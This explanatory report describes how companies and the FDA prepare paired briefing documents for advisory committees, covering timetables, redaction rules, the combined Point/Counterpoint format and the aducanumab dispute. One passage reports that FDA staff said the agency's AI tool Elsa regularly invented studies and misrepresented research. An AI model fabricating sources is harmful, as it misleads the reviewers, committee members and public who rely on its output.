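# Paired company and agency briefing documents at FDA advisory committees, and their use for AI deployment decisions

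## What an FDA advisory committee is and what it is asked to do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, vaccines and many medical devices in the United States. For some of these decisions it first consults an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that meets in public, discusses the evidence and often votes on a question from the agency. The FDA counts 33 such committees, including one for medical devices that has 18 panels. Before a meeting on a particular product, the members usually receive two briefing documents on the same evidence, one written by the company that wants approval and the other by the agency's reviewers. Together, these documents form a paired briefing.

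The company knows its product better than anyone and gains most from a favourable reading of the trials. The FDA's reviewers have nothing to sell, but by the time of the meeting they have worked on the application for months and may well hold a firm view. Committee members who read both briefing documents can check each against the other. People who decide whether to release an AI system face a similar difficulty, because the developer ordinarily holds most of the evidence and also wants to release the system. How well the FDA's arrangement would work for AI depends partly on the documents and partly on the conditions under which they are produced, above all the agency's power to keep a product off the market and its access to the company's data.

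### From application to decision

The FDA calls the company that applies for approval the sponsor or, in some documents, the applicant. The sponsor runs trials in patients and submits the results in a new drug application or, for biological products such as vaccines and cell therapies, a biologics license application. Federal regulations prohibit it from marketing a new drug before the date of approval (eCFR, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*). The sponsor therefore has the burden of proving that the product meets the legal standards for safety and effectiveness.

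In the first 60 days, the FDA checks only whether an application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to file one that is not. In February 2026, it refused to file Moderna's application for a flu vaccine that uses messenger RNA. Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, objected to the control group in the company's main trial, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm* ("adcomm" means an advisory committee meeting). The agency reversed its decision two weeks later after criticism, according to WKNO's *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023* (2026), and the application reached the vaccine committee in June.

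Under the *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a set of commitments that followed talks with industry, the FDA aims to act on 90 percent of the applications it accepts for new active substances within ten months of the 60-day filing date, or within six months for priority applications. Within 74 days of receiving an application, it tells the sponsor whether it provisionally plans a committee meeting. That meeting should take place at least two months before the deadline (six weeks for a priority application). A standard review lasts about a year from receipt, so the committee should meet by the end of the tenth month. The reviewers have nearly finished by then, because the FDA intends to complete its primary and secondary reviews before a "late-cycle" meeting with the sponsor, which takes place at least 12 days before the committee meets.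 Committee members are therefore the last to see the evidence, after the sponsor and the reviewers have been discussing it for most of a year.

Many applications never go to an advisory committee. The director of the review division, the FDA unit that analyses the application, usually decides whether to hold a meeting. By 2021, only 6 percent of the drugs the agency approved had gone to a committee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

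The FDA ends its review by sending the sponsor one of two letters. An approval letter allows the sponsor to sell the product. In a complete response letter, the FDA declines to approve the application in its present form and usually sets out its major scientific objections. The sponsor can then meet the reviewers to discuss what it would have to do next. In August 2024, Lykos Therapeutics received a complete response letter for a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder that combines MDMA with psychotherapy. An advisory committee had discussed the treatment on 4 June. The FDA asked for further studies, and Lykos itself noted that the agency's objections echoed the committee's (FDLI, *From Secret Tests to Therapy Trials*, 2025).

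The FDA does not have to follow a committee's advice. The federal rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, gives the Commissioner, who heads the FDA, "sole discretion" over the action to take on any matter that a committee considers. The agency has approved products that committees voted against and rejected products that they endorsed.

### Who takes part, and what they owe

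The sponsor wants approval, preferably for a wide group of patients. In return for a hearing, it should give the agency a complete application and the committee a sober account. The FDA's 2008 guidance on briefing materials, *Advisory Committee Meetings*, warns sponsors against promotional statements and against claims that go beyond their studies' conclusions.

The review division owes the sponsor a timely decision and owes the public a judgement under the legal standards. Its staff, who include physicians and statisticians, write the agency's briefing document and present it at the meeting. The FDA chooses to hold the meeting, drafts the question on which the committee votes, and makes the decision afterwards, so the agency and the sponsor are not equal parties, as they would be in court. The committee adds the view of people who work for neither the agency nor the sponsor.

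A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair, and they serve terms of one to four years. The eCFR defines the committee as a source of independent expertise, not an advocate for any interest. In practice, the FDA also seats some people for their inside knowledge of a particular interest. Most committees have a consumer representative and an industry representative, and a patient representative joins when the topic calls for one. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the Commissioner, announced limits on drug-company employees serving as members, citing conflicts of interest. The Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC), which reviews cancer drugs, still had an industry representative at its meeting on 30 April 2026, but she had no vote.

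Temporary members are experts whom the FDA adds for a single meeting, usually with a vote, because the standing members lack some specialty. They can outnumber the standing members. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), nine people voted at each of the two sessions on 30 April: three standing members and six temporary ones, including a patient representative. Without temporary members, a committee may not know the disease in question well. In 2025, a hiring freeze kept the FDA from recruiting them for a cancer meeting on four separate applications. An agency insider called the result "absolute chaos" in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. That description comes from one anonymous source, though the missing expertise could plausibly have caused such problems.

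The designated federal officer is a government employee who oversees procedure. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the committee can meet only with this officer present and on an agenda the officer has approved, and it must stop if the officer adjourns the meeting in the public interest. The chair, who is a committee member, runs the discussion and must see that the sponsor and the FDA both get a balanced presentation.

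### Why the agency's document is more than a comment

A sponsor's application contains data on individual patients as well as tables of results. The FDA's statisticians can therefore rerun the sponsor's analysis, change its assumptions (for example, about patients who dropped out), and examine groups of patients that the sponsor did not report separately. An outside critic with only the sponsor's summary could point out weak arguments but could not redo the analysis to see whether the results change.

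A dispute over a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, illustrates the difference. Capricor Therapeutics sought approval for deramiocel, a cell therapy for the heart damage that the disease causes. A trial's primary endpoint is the main outcome used to judge whether a treatment works, and investigators name it in advance so that they cannot pick whichever result turns out best. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns*, FDA reviewers concluded in their briefing documents that Capricor's main trial had missed its primary endpoint. They added that they could not identify any subgroup of patients who might benefit, a search that requires patient-level data. Capricor used a revised statistical plan to argue that the trial did show a benefit. The committee voted 9 to 3 against the therapy. Because they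 had both analyses of the trial, several members could see that the results depended too much on the choice of statistical method.

Committee members generally work from summaries. The public certainly does, because the FDA's 2008 guidance treats complete sets of patient records as exempt from disclosure.

### The duty to publish

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs how US agencies use outside panels. It requires meetings to be open to the public unless the President or the head of the agency closes a portion in writing, with reasons. Section 10(b) lets the public inspect the reports, working papers, studies and other documents that an agency makes available to a committee or that anyone prepares for it, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which protect, for example, trade secrets and personal privacy. Committee members receive the complete documents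 but may not discuss the exempt parts in open session.

Section 10(b) contains no deadline. The FDA interprets it as requiring publication before or at the meeting whenever practicable. Its policy is to post the sponsor's document and its own at the same time, normally at least two full business days before the meeting.

The law requires briefing documents to be published, but nothing in section 10 requires the FDA to write one. The agency chooses to do so for most meetings, so the pairing of company and agency documents is a custom. The publication requirement still shapes these documents, because everyone who writes for a committee knows that outsiders, some with money at stake, will read the text within days. Moderna's share price rose 28 percent in the week of the June 2026 vaccine meeting, after the release of briefing documents in which the FDA's reviewers raised only a few uncertainties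 about the flu vaccine.

### A meeting day

In the usual order the sponsor presents first and the FDA second, and members then put questions to both. An open public hearing follows, at which anyone with an interest may speak. After that the members discuss the agency's questions among themselves, vote, and explain their votes. The order can change. On 30 April 2026, when the cancer committee took up two AstraZeneca drugs, the public spoke before either side had presented. The FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) April 30, 2026 Agenda* (2026) laid out the morning like this:

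| Start | Item | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Call to order and introductions | 5 |
| 8:05 | Conflict of interest statement | 5 |
| 8:10 | FDA opening remarks | 15 |
| 8:25 | Open public hearing | 30 |
| 8:55 | Sponsor's presentation | 45 |
| 9:40 | FDA's presentation | 45 |
| 10:25 | Break | 10 |
| 10:35 | Clarifying questions | 25 |
| 11:00 | Discussion and vote | 60 |

AstraZeneca and the FDA had equal time for their main presentations. AstraZeneca had five speakers, including two university cancer specialists who did not work for the company, while the FDA had one, a clinical reviewer. Seven people spoke at the public hearing, including cancer doctors and a nurse from a patient organisation.

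Federal rules guarantee a public hearing at every advisory committee meeting, and the hearing can bring in material that neither briefing document contains. The rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets interested persons present "relevant information or views". Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Conduct Could Take Center Stage in Lykos Appeal* reported that Lykos, preparing to appeal against its complete response letter, objected that the committee had focused on information from outside the application and the briefing book. This was a fair point, since a sponsor can hardly prepare an answer to evidence it has not seen. But a committee limited to the two briefing documents would be a weaker check on both the sponsor and the agency.

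On the morning of 30 April, the committee considered camizestrant, a drug for a common type of advanced breast cancer. Doctors normally change treatment when scans show that the cancer has grown. In AstraZeneca's trial, SERENA-6, patients switched to camizestrant earlier, as soon as a blood test found a particular mutation in the tumour's DNA. The main measure was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. *FDA ODAC Live Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reported a median of at least 16 months with camizestrant and 9.2 months for patients who stayed on their existing drug, with a hazard ratio of 0.44 to 0.46. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so at any given time the patients on camizestrant were progressing or dying at a little under half the rate of the others.

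The FDA asked whether the trial had demonstrated a "clinically meaningful benefit". Three members said yes and six said no. Those in favour valued the delay in progression itself, which might postpone harsher treatments such as chemotherapy. Those against wanted evidence on overall survival, the time until death from any cause, and doubted that the trial had shown an early switch to be better than waiting for the scans. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, thought the members had become fixated on survival. She told McKenzie, in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, that both the company and the agency had said at the outset that the trial was too small to settle that question. The members disagreed about how much a delay in progression is worth to a patient, which the figures alone could not resolve.

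Members vote simultaneously and then give their reasons, which go into the minutes. For example, one committee voted 7 to 1, with one abstention, that the benefits of the prostate cancer drug capivasertib outweighed its risks. The member who abstained accepted the statistical result but worried about safety monitoring in ordinary practice. Several of the seven who voted yes said the drug would suit only some patients.

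A committee may also vote separately on different kinds of approval. At the June 2026 vaccine meeting, members voted 9 to 0 for full approval of Moderna's flu vaccine in people aged 50 to 64, and unanimously for accelerated approval in people 65 and over. Accelerated approval lets the FDA clear a product for a serious condition based on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The sponsor is then expected to confirm the benefit in later trials. Hayley Gans, a committee member, explained her vote partly by what the vaccine could do for messenger RNA technology in general, a reason no one could have learned from the vote count.

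## Preparing the two documents: timetable, contents and who sees what

The FDA's guidance of August 2008 explains how sponsors and the agency's own staff should prepare briefing documents for open advisory committee meetings on every kind of product the agency regulates. The FDA still lists it on its website under *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*. Most of the guidance consists of recommendations, and a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the law. But if a sponsor misses its deadline, the FDA does not intend to pass the document on to the committee members, so they will not consider it before the meeting.

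The procedure is based on two separate documents. Pink Sheet's *Point-Counterpoint* reports that the FDA's cancer divisions began trying a combined document in 2019, but that Peter Stein, then director of the Office of New Drugs, expected most other drug offices to keep the two separate.

### The timetable and the balance between the authors

The deadlines count backwards from the meeting in business days, so the first step comes about eleven weeks ahead.

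| Business days before the meeting | Sponsor | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | | Notifies the sponsor and explains the focus of the meeting |
| 42 | Submits a complete and a redacted version, if it claims that some content is confidential | |
| 41 to 28 | Defends its redactions | Reviews the redactions and decides on them |
| 22 | Submits its final document | |
| 21 to 14 | | Sends both complete documents to members, and the public version of its own to the sponsor |
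| 13 to 9 | Checks the FDA's document for confidential content | Discusses any objections |
| 7 | | Gives its final decision on redactions and sends both documents for posting |
| 2 or more | | Posts both documents at the same time |

The FDA first chooses the subject of the meeting. When it notifies the sponsor, it explains that focus and may suggest what the sponsor's document should cover. The sponsor should then include only information related to that issue, which makes the two documents easier to compare. But the timetable has no step at which a sponsor can contest the FDA's choice of issue. The FDA does not start much earlier because it may not yet have identified the issues fully, and the documents could then miss what the committee needs to discuss.

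The sponsor's document is due on day 22, before the FDA has finished its own. FDA reviewers then have between one and eight business days to read the sponsor's case and adjust their text before it goes to members. Since the sponsor usually speaks first at the meeting as well, the FDA can respond both in writing and in person. There is a fair argument for this order, since the sponsor has the burden of proof and reviewers can write a more useful document if they know what the sponsor claims. However, the sponsor never gets to answer the FDA's document in writing.

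A sponsor that wants to keep some information confidential must submit its document much earlier, sending a complete version and a redacted one on day 42. The FDA's review staff receive the complete version the next day, which gives them at least four weeks with the sponsor's argument before their own document goes to members. From day 28 the sponsor cannot add any new information. These conditions give sponsors a good reason to write a document that the FDA can publish in full, which the agency strongly encourages. The FDA checks such a document for breaches of personal privacy but not for trade secrets, so the sponsor risks disclosing any that it left in by mistake.

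The short interval after day 22 can also work against the FDA. 3D Communications, a consultancy that prepares sponsors for these meetings, says in *The Debrief on Briefing Documents* that the first rule is to include no data the FDA has not yet seen. It considers new analyses of data the agency already has acceptable. Reviewers could therefore first see a new analysis on day 22 and have at most eight business days to check it before sending their own text to members. Even with the patient-level data, that is not long to check a result that depends on contested statistical choices.

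### Where the sponsor can answer

The sponsor first sees the FDA's document at about the same time as the committee. Between days 13 and 9, it may object to the release of particular information, the only kind of objection the guidance allows for. If the two sides cannot agree, the sponsor can ask a federal court to stop the release. The FDA will then withhold the disputed information and may postpone the meeting until the matter is resolved.

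So the sponsor has a strong right to protect its secrets but no comparable right to dispute the FDA's reasoning. If the sponsor thinks the reviewers should have counted patients they left out, it can tell them so, but the guidance does not require them to change the text or send the members a reply. The guidance also has no provision for a sponsor's errata sheet, but the FDA reserves the right to post a correction if it finds the sponsor's document misleading or promotional.

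The FDA can skip even this limited review if it decides that nothing in its document could count as a sponsor's confidential information. The sponsor may then first read the document online. The agency is unlikely to skip the review when a product is being considered, since the document will normally discuss the sponsor's unpublished results.

The sponsor has to answer the FDA's document in its slides, its oral presentation and its replies to members' questions. It receives that document roughly three to four weeks before the meeting, which is enough time to build a presentation around the disagreements. But its speaking time is limited: 3D Communications puts the usual maximum at 75 minutes, and AstraZeneca had 45 minutes for camizestrant in April 2026.

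Sponsors can also try to answer the FDA's objections in advance. They usually know most of these by the time they write, after months of discussion with the reviewers. The consultancy advises sponsors to raise weaknesses themselves, so that they do not appear to be hiding anything, and to test the document in two mock meetings before it is due. A sponsor that does this well can give members a reply to the FDA before it has read the FDA's document, although it cannot prepare for objections that the reviewers think of late.

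### What the public gets, and when

Posting both documents at the same time keeps either the company or the agency from reaching journalists and investors first. The two-day minimum doubled the existing lead time when the agency first proposed it in a draft guidance, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Aims To Up Transparency By Making Panel Materials Public Sooner*.

Outsiders still have far less time than committee members, who receive the documents at least 14 business days before the meeting if the FDA keeps to its timetable. In comments to the agency, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) argued that people cannot properly study dozens or hundreds of complex pages in two days. People who want to speak at the open public hearing have even less time, because they often have to submit their slides on the day the documents appear. Public Citizen asked the FDA to publish the documents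 five to seven full business days before the meeting and to give these speakers at least two full days to prepare slides.

Publishing the documents earlier seems a modest request. Under the FDA's timetable, which counts down to the hearing, the last dispute over confidential content should end on day 7, so the agency could publish on day 5 or 6 without either the company or the agency having to write faster. The agency would have less time to deal with late problems, but speakers at the hearing could respond to the documents and not only to what they already knew about the product.

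The FDA posts the sponsor's document on its website with a disclaimer, so that readers do not mistake publication for endorsement. In the disclaimer, the agency attributes the statements to the sponsor, adds that the "FDA does not necessarily agree" with them, and says that it has not made a final determination on the issues.

### What may go in and what stays confidential

The content rules apply mainly to the sponsor. The FDA asks it to leave out promotional claims, speculation about clinical or commercial implications that the data do not support, and anything defamatory, irrelevant or intemperate. These rules probably remove the worst advertising, but the sponsor can still choose which results to emphasise. Committee members can check that choice against the FDA's document.

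The rules on confidentiality favour disclosure of the evidence that members need. The FDA will generally publish:

- summaries of safety and effectiveness data, including side effects
- written analysis of those data
- trial protocols and statistical analyses
- the proposed product label.

A sponsor that wants to withhold any of these must show that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The FDA recognises that some of this information might be confidential earlier in development, but considers it fair to publish once a committee has to discuss it.

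The agency will generally withhold manufacturing processes, quality-control information, supplier names, production costs and complete patient records, though a summary of what happened to one patient can still appear.

The sponsor has to explain each redaction in detail and should tell readers how much it has removed, for example by stating that two paragraphs are missing. It cannot easily claim that information is secret if it plans to discuss it in the open meeting. Once the FDA has accepted a claim of secrecy, the sponsor should not bring up the information there. Without this rule, a company could hide a result from outside critics and then use it to persuade the committee.

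The FDA identifies the exempt passages for members, who may not discuss them in open session. A member whose doubts come from a confidential manufacturing problem could vote on those doubts without being able to explain them fully. For most drugs this should matter little, since the main evidence on benefits and harms is public. It could be a bigger problem for AI, because the decision may depend on details of safeguard failures that nobody should publish.

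### What the documents contain

A sponsor's document for a new drug usually follows the order in which the company developed the drug. 3D Communications lists the common parts: an executive summary, background on the disease and the need for new treatments, background on the product, and its clinical pharmacology, meaning how it behaves in the body. The document then gives an overview of the trials and the regulatory history, the efficacy and safety results, a risk management plan, and a conclusion that weighs the benefits against the risks. The consultancy recommends an executive summary of 10 to 15 pages, because some members will read only that part in full.

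The FDA's guidance contains no such outline for the agency's own document, which draws on much of the same material, such as trial protocols and summaries of safety and effectiveness. It is particularly valuable for the reviewers' own analysis, which members cannot get from the sponsor. In the deramiocel case, a member who read only Capricor's argument for its revised statistical plan would have had a much more favourable picture of the trial than one who also read the reviewers' analysis.

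The two documents repeat a good deal because both have to describe the disease, the trials and the main results before discussing what the results mean. Members may have to read through pages of agreement to find the points in dispute. Some repetition is deliberate. 3D Communications tells sponsors to use the same key messages in the document and the presentation so that members will remember them better. This is sensible advice for a sponsor, but the repetition takes up the committee's time without adding evidence.

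### How much members read, and which document they trust

The most direct figures on how members read the documents come from a 2015 3D Communications poll of 340 former members of the FDA's drug committees. Thirty percent said they spent four hours or less on both documents together, and 26 percent went beyond the executive summary only for key data sections or specific figures. Eighty-six percent preferred documents under 100 pages, with a summary for each section.

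A member who spends four hours reading two 100-page documents has a little over a minute for each page, tables included. The poll's figures deserve some caution, because the consultancy sells help with writing such documents and published neither a response rate nor the wording of its questions. Members were also describing their own diligence, and any who exaggerated probably claimed to have read more than they did. The poll still gives a strong reason to put the main disagreements in the executive summary, because many members may never see an important objection that appears only on page 70.

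Members seem to care about the written material. *US FDA Advisory Panel Members' Assessment of Premarket Approval Process* (Alam, Shi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed voting members of the FDA's medical device panels and received usable answers from 64 of the 92 eligible members. Of those who answered the question, 83 percent called the written information they read before a meeting very or extremely influential. The figure was 74 percent for live presentations and about 17 percent for public comments.

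The panellists surveyed considered written information from the FDA more important than the sponsor's, by 79 percent to 22 percent. For live presentations, the gap narrowed to 64 percent to 36 percent. The survey found no difference in importance between the FDA and the sponsor in answering the panel's questions.

These answers date from 2017 and concern devices, so drug committees today may differ. The reason members preferred the FDA's text is also unclear. They may have compared the documents and found the agency's more reliable, or they may have trusted the FDA because it had nothing to sell. If it was mostly trust, a mistake in the FDA's document could do more harm than one in the sponsor's, and the lack of a written reply would be a more serious weakness. Question time would also be especially valuable to the sponsor, because members gave its contributions there about as much weight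 as the agency's.

Shorter documents would not satisfy everyone. In the same survey, 34 percent of panellists found the usual information on serious adverse events too superficial, and 42 percent said the same of information on long-term use and outcomes. Some asked for more on study design and for an expert statistician's analysis, while one complained of too much statistical detail from the FDA. Three-quarters still said the evidence as a whole was often or almost always enough for them to feel very comfortable making a decision. A short summary followed by a detailed, well-indexed body would probably serve these readers better than a strict page limit.

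The FDA can also reduce how much committee members have to read by asking them a narrower question. An undated trade report, Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Topics Will Narrow In Response To HRG Suit*, described a plan to do this after a lawsuit, so that committees would receive less information from each application. A narrower question saves time, but it also gives the agency more control over what members see, and the committee may miss a problem outside the question.

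### When the documents are late

If the sponsor's document is late, the members may not receive it before the meeting, but the FDA sets no penalty for its own lateness. If unforeseen difficulties prevent the agency from posting the documents in advance, it will provide paper copies at the meeting, so the audience would be reading the evidence while the speakers discussed it.

The agency can also be late because reviewers cannot finish the document until they have largely finished the review. In 1992, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, discussed whether the FDA should schedule meetings one or even two years ahead. The committee noted that the sponsor would then have to submit all its data on time, and the FDA would have to complete its review and distribute the material on schedule. The 2008 timetable is much less ambitious, since it covers only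 the last eleven weeks, and it works only if the reviewers are ready by then.

### AI tools at the FDA

FDA reviewers could now draft parts of a briefing document with Elsa, an AI tool the agency introduced in June 2025. In May 2026, the FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0 for all staff, including scientific reviewers. Its new features include generating documents, analyzing data and producing charts. The agency did not mention briefing documents in the announcement, so it does not show that reviewers use Elsa to write them.

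Officials at a 2026 conference said they already use Elsa and similar tools for literature review, summarising and drafting, according to the law firm Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. They also reported 98 percent accuracy for AI-assisted redaction of records requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Redacting briefing documents is similar work, but even a small error rate matters there because the FDA cannot make a trade secret confidential again after posting it.

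Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, said over 80 percent of staff use generative AI, up from about 1 percent who used it regularly in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. The article also reported that several employees told CNN in summer 2025 that Elsa regularly invented studies and misrepresented research. Walsh acknowledged at the time that it could do so. Those complaints concern earlier versions, and the FDA states that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and outputs. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that it is uncertain how quickly the agency will extend its use of AI after high-level turnover.

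An invented study in an FDA briefing document would be a serious problem under the present timetable. The sponsor might well notice it, since it knows the research on its own product well. But members would receive the document at about the same time as the sponsor, and the sponsor's formal right of review covers only confidentiality. Unless the FDA agreed to correct the text, the sponsor would have to explain the mistake at the meeting, to members who had already read the FDA's document and trust it more than the sponsor's.

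## Two separate documents or one combined document

Committee members who receive two briefing documents have to match the sponsor's argument on each issue with the FDA's, which may be many pages into the other document. The agency's cancer divisions try to spare them this work with a combined briefing document, which has separate sections by the sponsor and the FDA. The divisions call this format Point/Counterpoint.

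The most controversial combined document came from outside oncology. In November 2020, the FDA's neurology reviewers and the company Biogen gave one to the committee considering aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The meeting went badly for both, and opponents of combined documents still cite it. The case is a weaker argument against the oncology format than it first appears, because the neurology reviewers and Biogen wrote their document very differently.

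### How the oncology format works

In a draft guidance for sponsors, the FDA (2024) offers the format as an option for cancer products. Sponsors in other fields can ask their review division about it. The steps are:

1. The sponsor tells the FDA that it is interested, ideally when the two first discuss the meeting.
2. The FDA sends a blank template within two weeks of deciding that the product will go to the committee.
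3. The sponsor fills in its sections and explains its positions in no more than 35 pages, including tables and figures. Appendices may add up to 20 pages. All of this is due at least eight weeks before the meeting.
4. The reviewers finish their own review of the application and then add the FDA's assessment, issue by issue, in separate sections.
5. The sponsor sees the FDA's assessment once the document is final.

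The reviewers do not edit the sponsor's text. If they think a claim in it is wrong, they explain why in their own section, so members can read the claim and the objection together. The guidance describes the process as "not iterative" and rules out discussion between the sponsor and the reviewers while they write. A sponsor may ask only how to complete its sections. Later changes go into an addendum or a list of errata, though the guidance does not settle whether a sponsor could use an addendum to answer the FDA's criticisms.

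The sponsor's deadline for a combined document is eight weeks, or about 40 business days, before the meeting, compared with 22 business days for a separate document. The earlier deadline gives reviewers roughly four to five weeks with the sponsor's argument, when they might otherwise have a single day. The sponsor loses more than three weeks of writing time, unless a confidentiality claim would have moved its deadline earlier anyway.

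The 35-page limit in the guidance also applies only to the sponsor, but on its web page for *Project Point/Counterpoint*, the FDA applies the limit to the whole document. A sponsor would need to settle this with the review division before starting to write.

Richard Pazdur, who then ran the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence, announced the combined format at a conference in 2019. According to Pink Sheet's *The Pazdur Effect*, the first case was an application for a further use of the cancer drug Keytruda. The committee met on 17 December that year. By December 2024, the FDA had used combined documents for 13 products or topics at eight cancer committee meetings. Its guidance on the format, *Combined Food and Drug Administration and Sponsor Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2024), was still labelled "Draft" and "Not for implementation" on the agency's website in July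 2026. The label has had little practical effect, since the cancer divisions had already used the format for five years when the draft appeared.

### Aducanumab and a year of joint analysis

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials with the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. The company stopped both in March 2019, after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. That analysis covered only data up to December 2018, and the fuller results from the two trials conflicted. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 23 percent more slowly than patients on placebo, according to *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*, by the research news site Alzforum. The difference was about 0.4 points on an 18-point dementia scale.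 In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

In June 2019, the FDA and Biogen agreed to jointly analyse the data on the drug, whose trade name is Aduhelm. Staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce later investigated what followed. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, including at least 40 meetings of a joint working group. The full number is unknown because the FDA did not keep a clear record.

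Biogen explained the conflicting results by saying that too few patients in Study 301 had received enough of the high dose. The FDA's neurology reviewers came to regard Study 301 as no obstacle to approval. Tristan Massie, the agency's statistician on the application, disagreed, and told colleagues at an internal presentation in September 2019 that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness. Around October, the neurology reviewers stopped inviting the statisticians to the working group. These details come from an internal FDA review, parts of which the House committees published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). So the disagreement inside the agency was more than a year old when the advisory committee met.

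### A negotiated document

The neurology reviewers used the cancer divisions' format but did not follow their procedure. They worked with Biogen on the text for months and shared drafts of the FDA's responses with the company. On 9 October 2020, they asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the FDA had drafted for its own section into the company's section, where it appears in the final document.

A committee member would have read that paragraph as Biogen's opinion and the FDA's comments after it as a second opinion. A single paragraph probably changed few minds, but it meant readers could no longer rely on the headings to know who had written what, which a combined document must above all make clear.

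The statisticians first saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due, and at least a month after the others had begun writing. The neurology reviewers made several changes in response to the comments. Even so, the internal review found that the document did not appear to give the two groups' views equal weight, and that its joint part arguably put the case for approval first. According to Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, the statisticians' managers insisted on including a separate statistical review in the package. The committee could therefore read Massie's objections in his own words.

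The combined format was also less established than it might seem from the House committees' count of nine earlier combined documents, which relied on FDA officials. Several of the nine seem to date from 2021, since an archived FDA page lists only two cancer committee meetings with a combined document before November 2020.

The FDA released the briefing material on 4 November, two days before the meeting. Biogen's shares rose 44 percent, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*. Investors evidently took the material as a sign that the agency sided with Biogen.

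### The statistician's dissent

Massie's main objection concerned the placebo group in Study 302. Partway through both trials, Biogen had raised the maximum dose for carriers of a gene variant that makes a particular side effect more likely, and it argued that this higher dose had produced the benefit. If so, patients in the high-dose group should have declined more slowly after the change than before it. Alzforum reported that Massie found little difference in their rate of decline. The placebo group, however, declined more after the change, by an average of 1.75 points compared with 1.51 before it. The apparent benefit could therefore have come from a chance worsening in the placebo group.

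He also doubted that the trial had kept patients from knowing which treatment they were on. About a third of the high-dose group developed abnormalities on brain scans, so doctors paused their treatment and monitored them, and these patients could guess that they were receiving the drug. The dementia ratings depend partly on what patients and their carers report, so expecting to benefit could have improved the scores. Biogen replied that leaving out the ratings made after the abnormalities appeared did not change the overall result. Massie answered that leaving them out made the treatment groups less comparable.

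Almost half the participants had no final measurement because Biogen had stopped the trial early. The company and the FDA had filled the gap with statistical simulation, which Massie considered less certain than a completed trial. He called for another study.

A paired briefing should give its readers a claim, an objection from someone with the data, and a reply, as this exchange does. But here the objection came from Massie, a statistician whose view the FDA's main text did not adopt. The agency also did not give Massie a slot in the day's programme, although its neurology reviewer presented.

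### The four votes

The FDA asked the committee four questions and, unusually, let members answer "uncertain". The table paraphrases the questions from the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). The vote counts for the first three come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020), and those for the fourth come from Oakes's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (2020).

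| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Study 302, leaving Study 301 aside, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all the analyses, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

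Several members objected to the first question itself. Michael Gold, the non-voting industry representative, did not see how anyone could separate two trials of identical design. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, estimated that a useless drug would have a 40 percent chance of producing two results this far apart, with an apparent benefit in one.

Members also complained about how the FDA presented the evidence. Oakes reported that some found it hard to tell the agency's perspective from Biogen's in the combined document. Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* described complaints that the document was biased towards the drug. Emerson called the proceedings "terrifically one-sided" and criticised the FDA for presenting the same conclusions as the sponsor. At least three members thanked Massie in their closing remarks.

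The combined document does not seem to have misled the committee, given the votes. But the members could compare it with Massie's review, which they found convincing. With only the main text, they would have read two authors who broadly agreed, and would have had to find the weaknesses in the placebo data themselves. Emerson might have found them, but most committees have few members with his training.

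### Approval on another ground

On 30 March 2021, Emerson and two other members, Caleb Alexander and Aaron Kesselheim, argued against approval in *JAMA*, according to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*. An internal FDA council discussed the drug on 31 March and 7 April. Most of its members also thought the evidence fell short of the standard for ordinary approval, and they generally recommended another trial.

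The FDA then turned to accelerated approval and granted it on 7 June 2021, using the removal of amyloid plaque as the early measure. The head of its Office of Biostatistics dissented. The FDA had never asked the advisory committee about approval on this basis. At the November meeting, Dunn had told members that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". Five members had agreed that the drug affected the biology of the disease, but that did not mean they agreed the effect would help patients. Three committee members resigned in protest over the approval.

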